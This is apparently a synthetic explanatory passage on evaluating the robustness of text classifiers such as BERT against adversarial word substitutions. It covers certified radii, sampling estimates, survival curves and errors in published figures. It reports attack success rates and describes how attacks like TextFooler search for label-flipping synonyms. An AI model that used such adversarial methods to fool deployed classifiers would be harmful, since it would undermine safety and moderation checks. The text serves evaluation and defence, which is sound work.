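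In practice, ε is often too small for this to give even one substitute. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses distances of 0.001 to 0.002 for a very small version of BERT, in which the two closest vocabulary entries are 0.030 apart, so a region of that size contains no word other than the original. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports that, for a small classifier, a distance of 0.0001 was less than the effect of an average typo, and 0.001 just reached the closest synonyms. The paper presents these comparisons as a rough guide to scale and warns against reading them as certificates for real substitutions.

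### Newer and larger models

In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have published exact or two-sided radii, measured in words, for models larger than BERT. Recent work on certification gives lower bounds, often in units other than words. Wang and colleagues report radii in words for a smoothed language model, and Liu and colleagues look for the largest distance a single word vector can safely move in small transformers. Bouri and colleagues check only whether the label stays the same under every combination of synonyms, so a text that withstands five replacements but not six fails the check.

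Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify convolutional networks against inserted, deleted and replaced characters. They train the network so that one edit can change its output by only a limited amount. They can then use the margin on the original text to compute the radius, the number of edits that cannot change the prediction, in a single run of the network. On AG News, they certify 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. A word substitution usually changes several characters, so radii this small cover few synonyms.

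In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "radius" in a weaker sense. Their program tests random changes and, by default, accepts a radius if it can show with high confidence that at most 1% of such changes flip the label. A text can pass this test even if replacing a single word flips its label.

Attacks on newer models provide upper bounds on the radius. Most of the adversarial examples that Fazla and colleagues found for a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa needed only one substitution. The radius for those texts is exactly 0, since it can't be negative, and no verifier is needed to establish this. But few of the human-judged fact-checking examples preserved the original meaning, so many of these radii may be above 0 with stricter substitution sets.

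For short texts and small budgets, model size is not the main obstacle to exhaustive checking, which needs only labels and so also works on a language model behind an API. Checking the text with 20 replaceable words at budget 2 takes about as many model calls as the AdaptDel smoothing tests used per text. The model must always give the same label to the same text, because otherwise running each version once would prove nothing.

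## Estimating the share of substitutions that fool the classifier

The radius depends only on the nearest adversarial example, so it does not show how common such examples are farther out. The earlier example text, with 20 replaceable words and five substitutes for each, has 3,175,476 versions within budget 4. A classifier that mislabels every version containing one particular substitute, and no others, has a radius of 0 because that one replacement flips the label, but it is wrong on only 4% of the versions. A classifier that mislabels every version with four replacements, and no others, has a radius of 3 but is wrong on 95% of the versions.

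The robust share, which was 22/27 for the toy review, captures this difference. As a formula, it is

$$PR(X) = \frac{|\{X' \in \Omega_r(X) : F(X') = y\}|}{|\Omega_r(X)|}$$

The two classifiers have robust shares of 96% and 5%. A share of exactly 100% means the space contains no adversarial example. Because exact counting is #P-hard, evaluators estimate the share for long texts from a random sample.

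### How many samples an estimate needs

Uniform sampling gives every text in the space the same chance of being drawn. If each of the *m* replaceable words has *s* substitutes, the program first picks the number of replacements *k* with a probability proportional to $\binom{m}{k} s^k$, then picks *k* positions and a substitute for each at random. Sampling is not uniform if the program instead picks four positions and takes any word from each substitution set, including the original. That method would return the unaltered text about once in 1,300 draws instead of once in 3.2 million.

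The estimate $\widehat{PR}$ is the fraction of the *N* sampled texts that the classifier labels correctly. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent draws can stray from the true value:

$$\Pr\left(|\widehat{PR} - PR| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$$

To keep the probability of a larger error at or below δ, we set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for *N*:

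$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For an error of 0.025 and a failure probability of 0.005, the sample size is 5.99 / 0.00125, or about 4,800. Yang and colleagues used 5,000.

The formula does not include the number of possible versions of a text, so 4,800 samples are enough even for a review with 10^31 versions. Halving the error margin takes four times as many samples, while making the failure probability ten times smaller takes only about 40% more. The guarantee applies to each text separately, so across 1,000 texts, up to five estimates on average could be off by more than 0.025. Keeping all 1,000 estimates within that margin, with an overall failure probability of 0.005, takes about 10,300 samples per text.

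### Random synonyms and chosen ones

Yang's team estimated the robust share by allowing substitutions in up to 25% of each text's words, the same cap they gave their attack. For BERT on IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded on 89.9% of the texts, but for 90.66% of the texts, more than nine in ten random versions kept the correct label. If the two samples are comparable, both results hold for at least 80% of the reviews.

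The samples differed. The attack used 1,000 correctly labelled reviews, while the team describes the other sample as 1,000 random test texts. Since 90.66% of 1,000 is not a whole number, the team probably left out some texts, perhaps the mislabelled ones.

The attack and the random versions differ even more in the number of words replaced. The attack needed only 4.52 replacements on average. An average review has 215 words, so the budget allows 53 replacements, and most random versions come close to that limit if enough words have substitutes.

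Yang and colleagues explain the result by treating adversarial examples as ordinary generalization errors, the mistakes any trained classifier makes on new texts. Suppose a writer chooses among synonyms at random. Every version of a review is then a text the writer could have produced, and the classifier gets a few of them wrong, as it does with other new reviews. An attacker needs only one mislabeled version, and a classifier that failed on one version in a thousand would still mislabel about 3,200 of the 3,175,476 versions above.

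This explains how both figures can be true, but attackers do not roll dice. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared random and deliberate choices directly. They picked words at random and replaced them with WordNet synonyms, chosen either at random or for the damage they did. The classifier was RoBERTa:

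| Texts | Unaltered | Random synonym | Most damaging synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 93.4% | 87.3% | 41.5% |
| SST-2 sentences | 94.9% | 87.2% | 68.9% |

On IMDB, random synonyms cost 6 points of accuracy and deliberately chosen ones cost 52.

Ordinary writers prefer common words, so they don't choose substitutes uniformly at random either. When Mozes's team replaced random words in IMDB reviews, the original words typically appeared about 2,000 times in the training data. The random substitutes typically appeared about 80 times, excluding those that never appeared there. When the team replaced rare words in the altered reviews with more common synonyms, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.0%. So rare words probably caused much of the loss in accuracy, and uniform sampling may overstate how often normal rewording fools a classifier.

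Some people do try to fool classifiers, however. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people attacking a sentiment classifier did about as well as algorithms and were much more efficient. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that people's substitutes were rarer than the original words, but that the difference was smaller than for four automated attacks.

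### Choosing a realistic distribution

An evaluator who knows the distribution of people's rewordings can sample from it instead, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random change drawn from a specified distribution leaves the label the same. The robust share is the special case in which all changes are equally likely.

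The choice of distribution can greatly change the result. If all 27 versions of the toy review are equally likely, the probability of a wrong label is 19%. If writers instead keep each original word 80% of the time and use each of its two substitutes 10% of the time, the probability is 1.9%.

The true distribution is rarely known, so in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Wang cited for CluCERT) search a family of distributions for the one that gives the classifier the lowest share of correct labels. For one image classifier, that share was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the worst distribution they found, and 0% under a strong attack. If the family includes every possible distribution, the worst one produces an adversarial example whenever one exists, so finding it is the same problem as finding an attack. Nobody seems to have applied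 this method to word substitutions, where a natural family would be distributions that favour common words.

### Why sampling cannot certify a text

Suppose all 5,000 sampled versions of a text keep the correct label. If the true failing share is *p*, the probability of this result is $(1 - p)^{5000}$, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.06% of the versions fail. In the space of 3,175,476 texts, up to about 1,900 could still be adversarial examples.

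Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit here, 1.7%, because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) recommend exact binomial calculations like this one when the failing share is close to zero. They also point out that a guarantee of this kind needs two numbers, the tolerated failing share and the confidence level, which makes results with different settings hard to compare.

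Drawing more samples lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. If the space contained only one adversarial example, 5,000 random draws would miss it 99.8% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 9.5 million draws, three times the number of checks needed to test every text once.

Uniform sampling also says little about small changes, because 95% of the texts in this space have four replacements:

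| Words replaced | Texts | Expected number in 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 7 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 224 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 4,768 |

The sample probably contains none of the 100 texts with a single replacement, so it probably wouldn't reveal the problem if the classifier failed on all of them. Running the classifier on all 4,851 texts with up to two replacements takes slightly less computation than the 5,000 draws and shows whether budget 2 is safe. The evaluator can then sample the texts with three and four replacements separately and report the share that fool the classifier at each distance.

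For very small failing shares, Zhao describes multi-level splitting, a more efficient method. The program draws random texts, keeps the ones closest to a wrong label, makes new variants of those, and repeats. If a tenth of the texts pass each of four stages, and passing the last stage means getting a wrong label, the estimated failing share is 0.1^4, or 0.01%. This method requires the classifier's scores, and it too gives an estimate instead of a proof. None of the 15 publications in Zhao's overview of estimators studies text classifiers, and most cover image classification.

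### Weak robustness

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, call a classifier weakly robust at a text if the robust share is above 2/3. Most of this team also worked on Yang's paper, and they again set the budget to 25% of the text's length. The table shows how often each classifier met the threshold:

| Texts | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 96.84% | 98.88% |
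| IMDB reviews | 96.94% | 97.61% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 85.95% | 96.96% |

These figures are higher than the classifiers' accuracy, which was 89.6% for BERT on short film reviews. A classifier that mislabels a text is unlikely to label two thirds of its variants correctly, so the team probably left out mislabelled texts or compared the classifier's label for each variant with its label for the original.

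Weak robustness is a low bar. A classifier can meet it and still mislabel more than a million of the 3,175,476 versions in the example. The team chose 2/3 because their defence labels a text by a vote over random versions of it, much as smoothing does, and any share above 1/2 makes the correct label win if there are enough votes. The probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

$$e^{-N(2PR - 1)^2 / 2}$$

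With a share of 2/3, 208 votes bring this below one in 100,000. With a share of 0.55, it would take about 2,300.

The formula covers votes around the text that the classifier receives. An attacker submits an altered text, which has different neighbours, so a high share around the original text does not guarantee a high share around the altered one. Smoothing certificates address this by bounding how far the vote can fall.

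In tests, though, the defence cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 82.6% to 3.1%, while accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.4%. These results combine the vote with an earlier step that swaps rare words for common ones. Some of the drop in TextFooler's success may come from random votes misleading its search, as happened with RanMASK.

*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets the user set ε, the tolerated share of failures, and searches for the largest distance at which the classifier stays within it. For a small image network, a verifier could usually prove safety only for changes of less than 2 brightness levels out of 255. With a tolerance of 0.1%, 70% of the test images passed at 18.49 levels. The test requires at least 9(1 − ε)/ε samples, which is about 9,000 for a tolerance of 0.1% and 90,000 for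 0.01%.

Mu and Lim avoid the threshold by averaging the share over all texts. This gives a single number for a classifier, but an average of 95% could mean that every text has a share of 95%, or that the classifier fails on every version of one text in 20 and on no version of the rest.

### Shares for single words

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measure how widely a single word can do harm. For each word *w* in the classifier's vocabulary, κ(*w*) is the fraction of correctly labelled texts that *w* can flip by replacing one word somewhere in the text. The overall measure ρ is the fraction of text-word pairs for which no position works, so

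$$\rho = 1 - \text{the average of } \kappa(w) \text{ over the vocabulary}$$

The exact calculation for BERT took 197 GPU hours on AG News and 115 on short film reviews:

| Texts | ρ | Texts flipped by a one-word attack |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.9% | 82.7% |
| Short film reviews | 83.8% | 93.5% |

As on IMDB, most substitutions don't change the classifier's prediction, but most texts have at least one that does. On film reviews, words among the most powerful 0.1% could flip the prediction for as many as 49.4% of the texts.

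ρ is not the robust share at budget 1. It covers the whole vocabulary of about 30,000 words, including words that change the meaning, and counts a pair as a failure if the word works at even one position. The attack applies filters for similarity and fluency, and human judges said that 87% of its news texts and 93% of its film reviews kept their original label.

Improving the average may also leave many texts open to attack. Xu's team retrained BERT on texts with one word changed, which raised their estimate of ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% for film reviews in the training data, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% for test reviews. The one-word attack still succeeded on 61.8% of the test reviews.

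### Estimates from 2025

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, tested two versions of BERT on SST-2 with up to 1,000 altered copies of each sentence. On average, one version still labeled 97.18% of the copies correctly, and the other 96.60%. Some of the failures may not be real errors, because the substitutes came from an ordinary word embedding and could include antonyms.

With 1,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.005, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 5.5 percentage points for a single sentence. The averages are much more precise because they cover 1,821 sentences. Levy's team try to get more from each sample by fitting a bell curve to the scores of the runner-up label. In principle, the tail of the curve can reveal failing shares too small to show up in 1,000 draws, but only if the scores follow that curve. The scores passed a statistical test for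 this on 81.6% of the sentences with one version of BERT and 75.1% with the other.

The team could compare the estimate for typos with an exact answer, because a sentence has few enough single-letter changes to try them all. For the better version of BERT, a sample of 500 sentences with 500 typos each gave a share of 94.44%, and trying every typo in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61%.

Researchers have also begun to train classifiers to keep their predictions unchanged under a high share of perturbations. *PRBench* (2025) compares 13 training methods on probabilistic robustness, worst-case robustness, accuracy and training efficiency.

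## Reporting results and checking a robustness claim

Most published robustness numbers describe a model rather than a single text. An evaluator computes them by running an attack, a verifier or both on every text in a test set and counting the outcomes. In the earlier example, attacks flip 30 of the 100 correctly labelled texts and interval bounds certify 50. Suppose the test set also contains 25 texts that the classifier mislabels before any substitution.

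| Measure | Texts | Share of all 125 | Share of the 100 labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 100 | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy under attack | 70 | 56% | 70% |
| True robust accuracy | 50 to 70 | 40% to 56% | 50% to 70% |
| Certified accuracy | 50 | 40% | 50% |

True robust accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example in the space. For one model, one space and one set of test texts, the measures always come in the same order:

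$$\text{certified} \le \text{true robust} \le \text{under attack} \le \text{unaltered}$$

Every certified text is robust, and no attack can flip a robust text. The 16-point gap between 40% and 56% comes from the 20 texts whose robustness neither program could determine.

Mu and Lim describe the same two bounds for classifiers in general. They warn that the gap between them is often large and that ranking models by accuracy under attack may put them in the wrong order. If a second model had a certified accuracy of 45% and an accuracy under attack of 52%, either model could be more robust. A model with a certified accuracy of 60% would be more robust than the first, whose accuracy under attack is 56%.

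An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results text by text, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends. Suppose one attack flips texts 1 to 4 out of ten and another flips texts 3 to 7. The first attack fails on 60% of the texts and the second on 50%, but both fail on only 30%.

### When the ordering fails

When certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack, the two numbers usually measure different things. SAFER, the smoothing method that replaces words with synonyms, had a certified accuracy of 87.4% on IMDB with BERT. Huang and colleagues, who proposed weak robustness, measured SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler as 85.5%. Bouri and Saoud list it as 9.5% for the same defence, dataset and attack.

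Different substitution sets probably explain much of this. Huang's team allowed at most five substitutes per word and capped the changes at 25% of the text. Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's original settings, which allow up to 50 candidates per word. SAFER's certificates cover only the words on its own list, so an attack that uses other words can succeed on a certified text.

The ordering can also fail if the evaluator certifies a smoothed classifier but attacks the base classifier. Even if the evaluator uses the same classifier for both, smoothing certificates can be wrong. At 95% confidence per text, an average of up to 100 out of 2,000 texts could receive a false certificate.

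Results also vary with the choice of test texts. A share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 texts and about 3 with 1,000. Huang's team attacked 200 texts, so sampling error alone could account for the 2-point difference between 87.4% and 85.5%.

### Denominators and timeouts

For BERT on short film reviews, Huang's team report that TextFooler had a success rate of 48.35% and reduced accuracy to 47.0%. These don't add up to 100% because the success rate is a share of the texts BERT labelled correctly before the attack, while accuracy is a share of all texts. The figures fit a sample in which BERT labelled 182 of 200 texts correctly and TextFooler flipped 88 of them. The success rate is then 88/182, and the accuracy under attack is 94/200.

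To convert one into the other, multiply:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{unaltered accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

This is exact only if both factors come from the same texts. Here BERT's accuracy on the whole test set was 89.6%, which gives 46.3% instead of 47.0%.

Timeouts create a similar problem. Suppose a verifier certifies 60 of 100 correctly labelled texts, finds adversarial examples for 20 and times out on the other 20. The robust share of these texts is between 60% and 80%. Leaving out the timeouts gives 75%, which looks exact but could be too high or too low. For certified accuracy, a timeout has to count as "not certified".

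If an attack times out, the text can count as having survived, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound. But a time limit then makes slow defences look more robust. The defence from Huang's team runs the classifier 256 times to label one text, so an attack gets far fewer queries per hour. The particle swarm attack took more than three hours per text against this defence of BERT on IMDB, so the team left out those results, which is better than reporting the texts as robust.

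### One dataset, two rankings

On the SNLI sentence pairs, the choice between a BiLSTM and BERT depends on the question. The first three rows below come from Yang and colleagues and the last from Huang's team. In the last two rows, the budget is 25% of the words.

| Measure | BiLSTM | BERT | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at budget 1 | 43.10% | 28.57% | BiLSTM |
| Certified at budget 2 | 23.13% | 11.99% | BiLSTM |
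| Flipped by the strongest attack | 76.4% | 84.5% | BiLSTM |
| More than 2/3 of random versions keep the correct label | 85.95% | 96.96% | BERT |

Different denominators don't explain the reversal. Even if the first three rows cover only correctly labelled texts, the BiLSTM stays ahead when we multiply by each model's accuracy to get shares of all texts. Its certified accuracy at budget 1 would be about 36%, compared with 26% for BERT, and its accuracy under attack would be about 20%, compared with 14%.

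A small example shows how both rankings can be right. Suppose there are ten texts with 100 versions each. Model A mislabels five versions each of eight texts and no versions of the other two. Model B mislabels 60 versions each of two texts and no versions of the other eight. An attacker who searches well enough can find a mislabeled version of eight texts for A but only two for B. However, A mislabels a random version 4% of the time, and B does so 12% of the time. BERT resembles A on SNLI, because most texts have at least one adversarial example but few texts have many.

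Going by these figures, the BiLSTM is therefore the better choice for this task if a developer expects attackers, and BERT is better if they expect only ordinary rewording. BERT also labels more unaltered texts correctly, 90.5% compared with 84.4%.

The ranking of two models can also depend on the attack. In the SNLI tests by Huang's team, TextFooler flipped 72.1% of texts for the BiLSTM and 69.9% for BERT, while the particle swarm flipped 50.9% and 71.1%. BERT looks slightly better with TextFooler alone and much worse with the particle swarm alone. The particle swarm was weak against the BiLSTM, since TextFooler flipped many more of the same texts. Counting a text as flipped if either attack succeeds would give at least 72.1% for the BiLSTM and at least 71.1% for BERT, which is too close to settle the order.

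### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers report the average number of words an attack replaced when it succeeded. This average can make a better attack look worse. Suppose attack A flips the classifier's prediction on five of ten texts, with three replacements each. Attack B flips the same five with two replacements each and the other five with eight. B does better on every text, but its average is 5 and A's is 3, because B's average includes the five hard texts on which A failed.

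The same error can affect comparisons between models. On SNLI, all three attacks that Yang's team ran changed a slightly larger share of the words for BERT than for the BiLSTM, which seems to make BERT more robust:

| Attack | BiLSTM: words changed | BiLSTM: texts flipped | BERT: words changed | BERT: texts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.76% | 59.2% | 15.83% | 63.6% |
| Particle swarm | 15.99% | 50.5% | 16.10% | 58.7% |
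| Beam method | 14.91% | 76.4% | 15.09% | 84.5% |

Yet all three attacks also flipped BERT's predictions more often. The differences in the average number of words changed are tiny, and the averages cover different texts, so they are not evidence that BERT is harder to fool.

One remedy is to report how many texts survive at each budget. For attacks A and B, the numbers are:

| Budget | Texts surviving A | Texts surviving B |
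|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 to 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 |

B never leaves more survivors than A. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends this kind of curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that results are hard to compare when one paper gives the success rate at a fixed budget and another gives the median size of the change. Both papers discuss continuous distances, but a curve is easier to draw for word substitutions because every budget is a whole number.

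If the evaluator needs a single number, they can take an average that counts every failure as one more than the largest budget tested. With a largest budget of 8, A's five failures count as 9 each, so its average is 6 and B's is still 5. This average equals the area under the survival curve, computed by adding the shares at budgets 0 to 8. It depends on the largest budget, so the evaluator has to report that budget too.

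A survival curve from an attack is an upper bound on the true curve. Certified accuracy at each budget gives a lower bound, and plotting both shows where the true curve can lie.

### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarize a model by its average certified radius, counting mislabelled texts as 0. For radii measured in words, this average is the sum of the certified accuracies:

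$$\text{average certified radius} = \sum_{k \ge 1} \text{certified accuracy at budget } k$$

A high sum can come from many texts with small radii or a few with large ones. In the earlier masking example, each copy of a 20-word text keeps two words. Suppose half the texts in a test set are positive, and one classifier labels every text positive. Its votes are unanimous, so it gets the maximum radius of 5 on the positive texts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 2.5. A second classifier labels every text correctly with 75% of the vote. Two changed words can lower that share to 55.5% and three to 46.6%, so its radius is 2 on every text. The first classifier has the higher average radius even though it ignores its input and mislabels half the texts.

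Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (not the Sun of TextVerifier), make this argument for image classifiers. They also show that the ranking can depend on how many random copies the evaluator draws. They compare a classifier that always gives the same label with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image:

| Copies per image | Always the same label | 90% correct votes everywhere |
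|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Improvements on easy images can also raise the average radius a lot. In Sun and colleagues' setting, raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a model, discarding hard images partway through. At one noise level, its average radius was 0.760, the highest of the seven methods they compared, but it labelled only 59.3% of the images correctly. A model given ordinary training with noise had an average radius of 0.562 and labelled 68.7% correctly.

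They conclude that researchers should stop using the average for smoothing. They suggest reporting certified accuracy at each radius instead, or the distribution of vote shares when the number of copies varies. For word substitutions, certified accuracy at each radius is the survival curve computed with certificates instead of attacks.

### Checking two recent papers

Bouri and colleagues (2026) report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, although it labels only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. Certified robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered texts. The 90.7% is accuracy under attack, measured only on texts that the CNN labelled correctly before they were altered.

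The comparison with older methods has the same problem. The paper repeats the figures for all the older methods from the 2025 paper by Bouri and Saoud, down to the last decimal. If those figures cover all texts, the results for the CNN on Yahoo with matching denominators are approximately:

| Training method | Under attack, all texts | Under attack, correct texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 54.8% | 86.8% |
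| ASCC (adversarial training) | 58.5% | 84.8% |
| ATFL (adversarial training) | 62.5% | 86.2% |
| Growth bounds, 2025 | 67.3% | 92.4% |
| Growth and curvature bounds, 2026 | 57.4% | 90.7% |

With either denominator, the 2026 method is behind the 2025 one. Over all texts, it is also behind both kinds of adversarial training.

The substitution sets don't match either. The paper defines the space by each word's eight nearest neighbours in GloVe, an ordinary word embedding, but the three attacks take their substitutes from WordNet, HowNet and a counter-fitted embedding. Even a perfect search with those lists would test robustness to a different set of substitutions. Two of the twelve gains in the main table also don't match the accuracies above them. One is printed as 15.8 points, but 88.6 minus 66.2 is 22.4.

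The second paper, CluCERT by Wang and colleagues, reports an average certified radius of 3.51 words on AG News, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.79. The standard deviation is therefore about 2.8 words, so many texts must have radii well below the average. The paper also plots certified accuracy at each number of changed words, which is the right way to show this spread.

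The accuracies under attack in the same paper are not upper bounds on those certified accuracies, because Wang's team computed the radii for GPT-3.5 but attacked Vicuna, using two programs that rely largely on misspellings.

The radii are also not proven lower bounds, because CluCERT fills gaps with synonyms of the attacker's words and, like RanMASK, replaces a worst-case factor in its formula with the vote share. In the 20-word masking example with two labels and a vote share of 75%, this replacement alone would raise the radius from 2 to 3.

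### A checklist for robustness claims

- Find out whether "certified" refers to a proof, a statement with a confidence level or a failed attack.
- Check that the attack and the certificate use the same classifier, substitution sets, budget and test texts.
- Identify the denominator. An accuracy under attack above the unaltered accuracy means that the two cover different texts.
- Look for the number of texts, and for what happened to timeouts and abstentions.
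- For an attack, look for the query limit and for signs that a stronger search would flip more texts.
- Ask whether an average includes the texts on which the attack failed, and prefer the share surviving at each budget.
- Check whether people judged that the substitutions keep the correct label.
- Recompute the differences and percentages that support the main claim.

The sentences below show how to word each type of claim. Some describe the toy review, and the others use made-up or earlier figures.

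| Claim | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeded | "Changing 'superb' to 'fine' and 'gripping' to 'absorbing' flips the label, so *R* is at most 1 for these substitution sets." |
| An attack failed | "Three attacks with 1,000 queries each found no adversarial example within budget 2, but one may exist." |
| A verifier succeeded | "We checked all seven texts within budget 1, and none of them changes the label." |
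| A smoothing certificate | "With 95% confidence, no replacement of up to five words changes the smoothed classifier's label. The base classifier has no certificate." |
| A robustness radius | "*R* is between 2 and 5: a verifier certified budget 2, and an attack succeeded with six replacements." |
| A robust share | "Of 5,000 versions drawn uniformly within budget 4, 96% kept the correct label. With 99.5% confidence, the true share is within 2.5 points of this." |
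| A score for a model | "Of 125 test texts, the classifier labels 80% correctly. At budget 2, 56% survive our attacks and 40% have a certificate." |
| A ranking | "On SNLI, the BiLSTM withstands every single replacement on more texts than BERT, but BERT more often withstands most random ones." |
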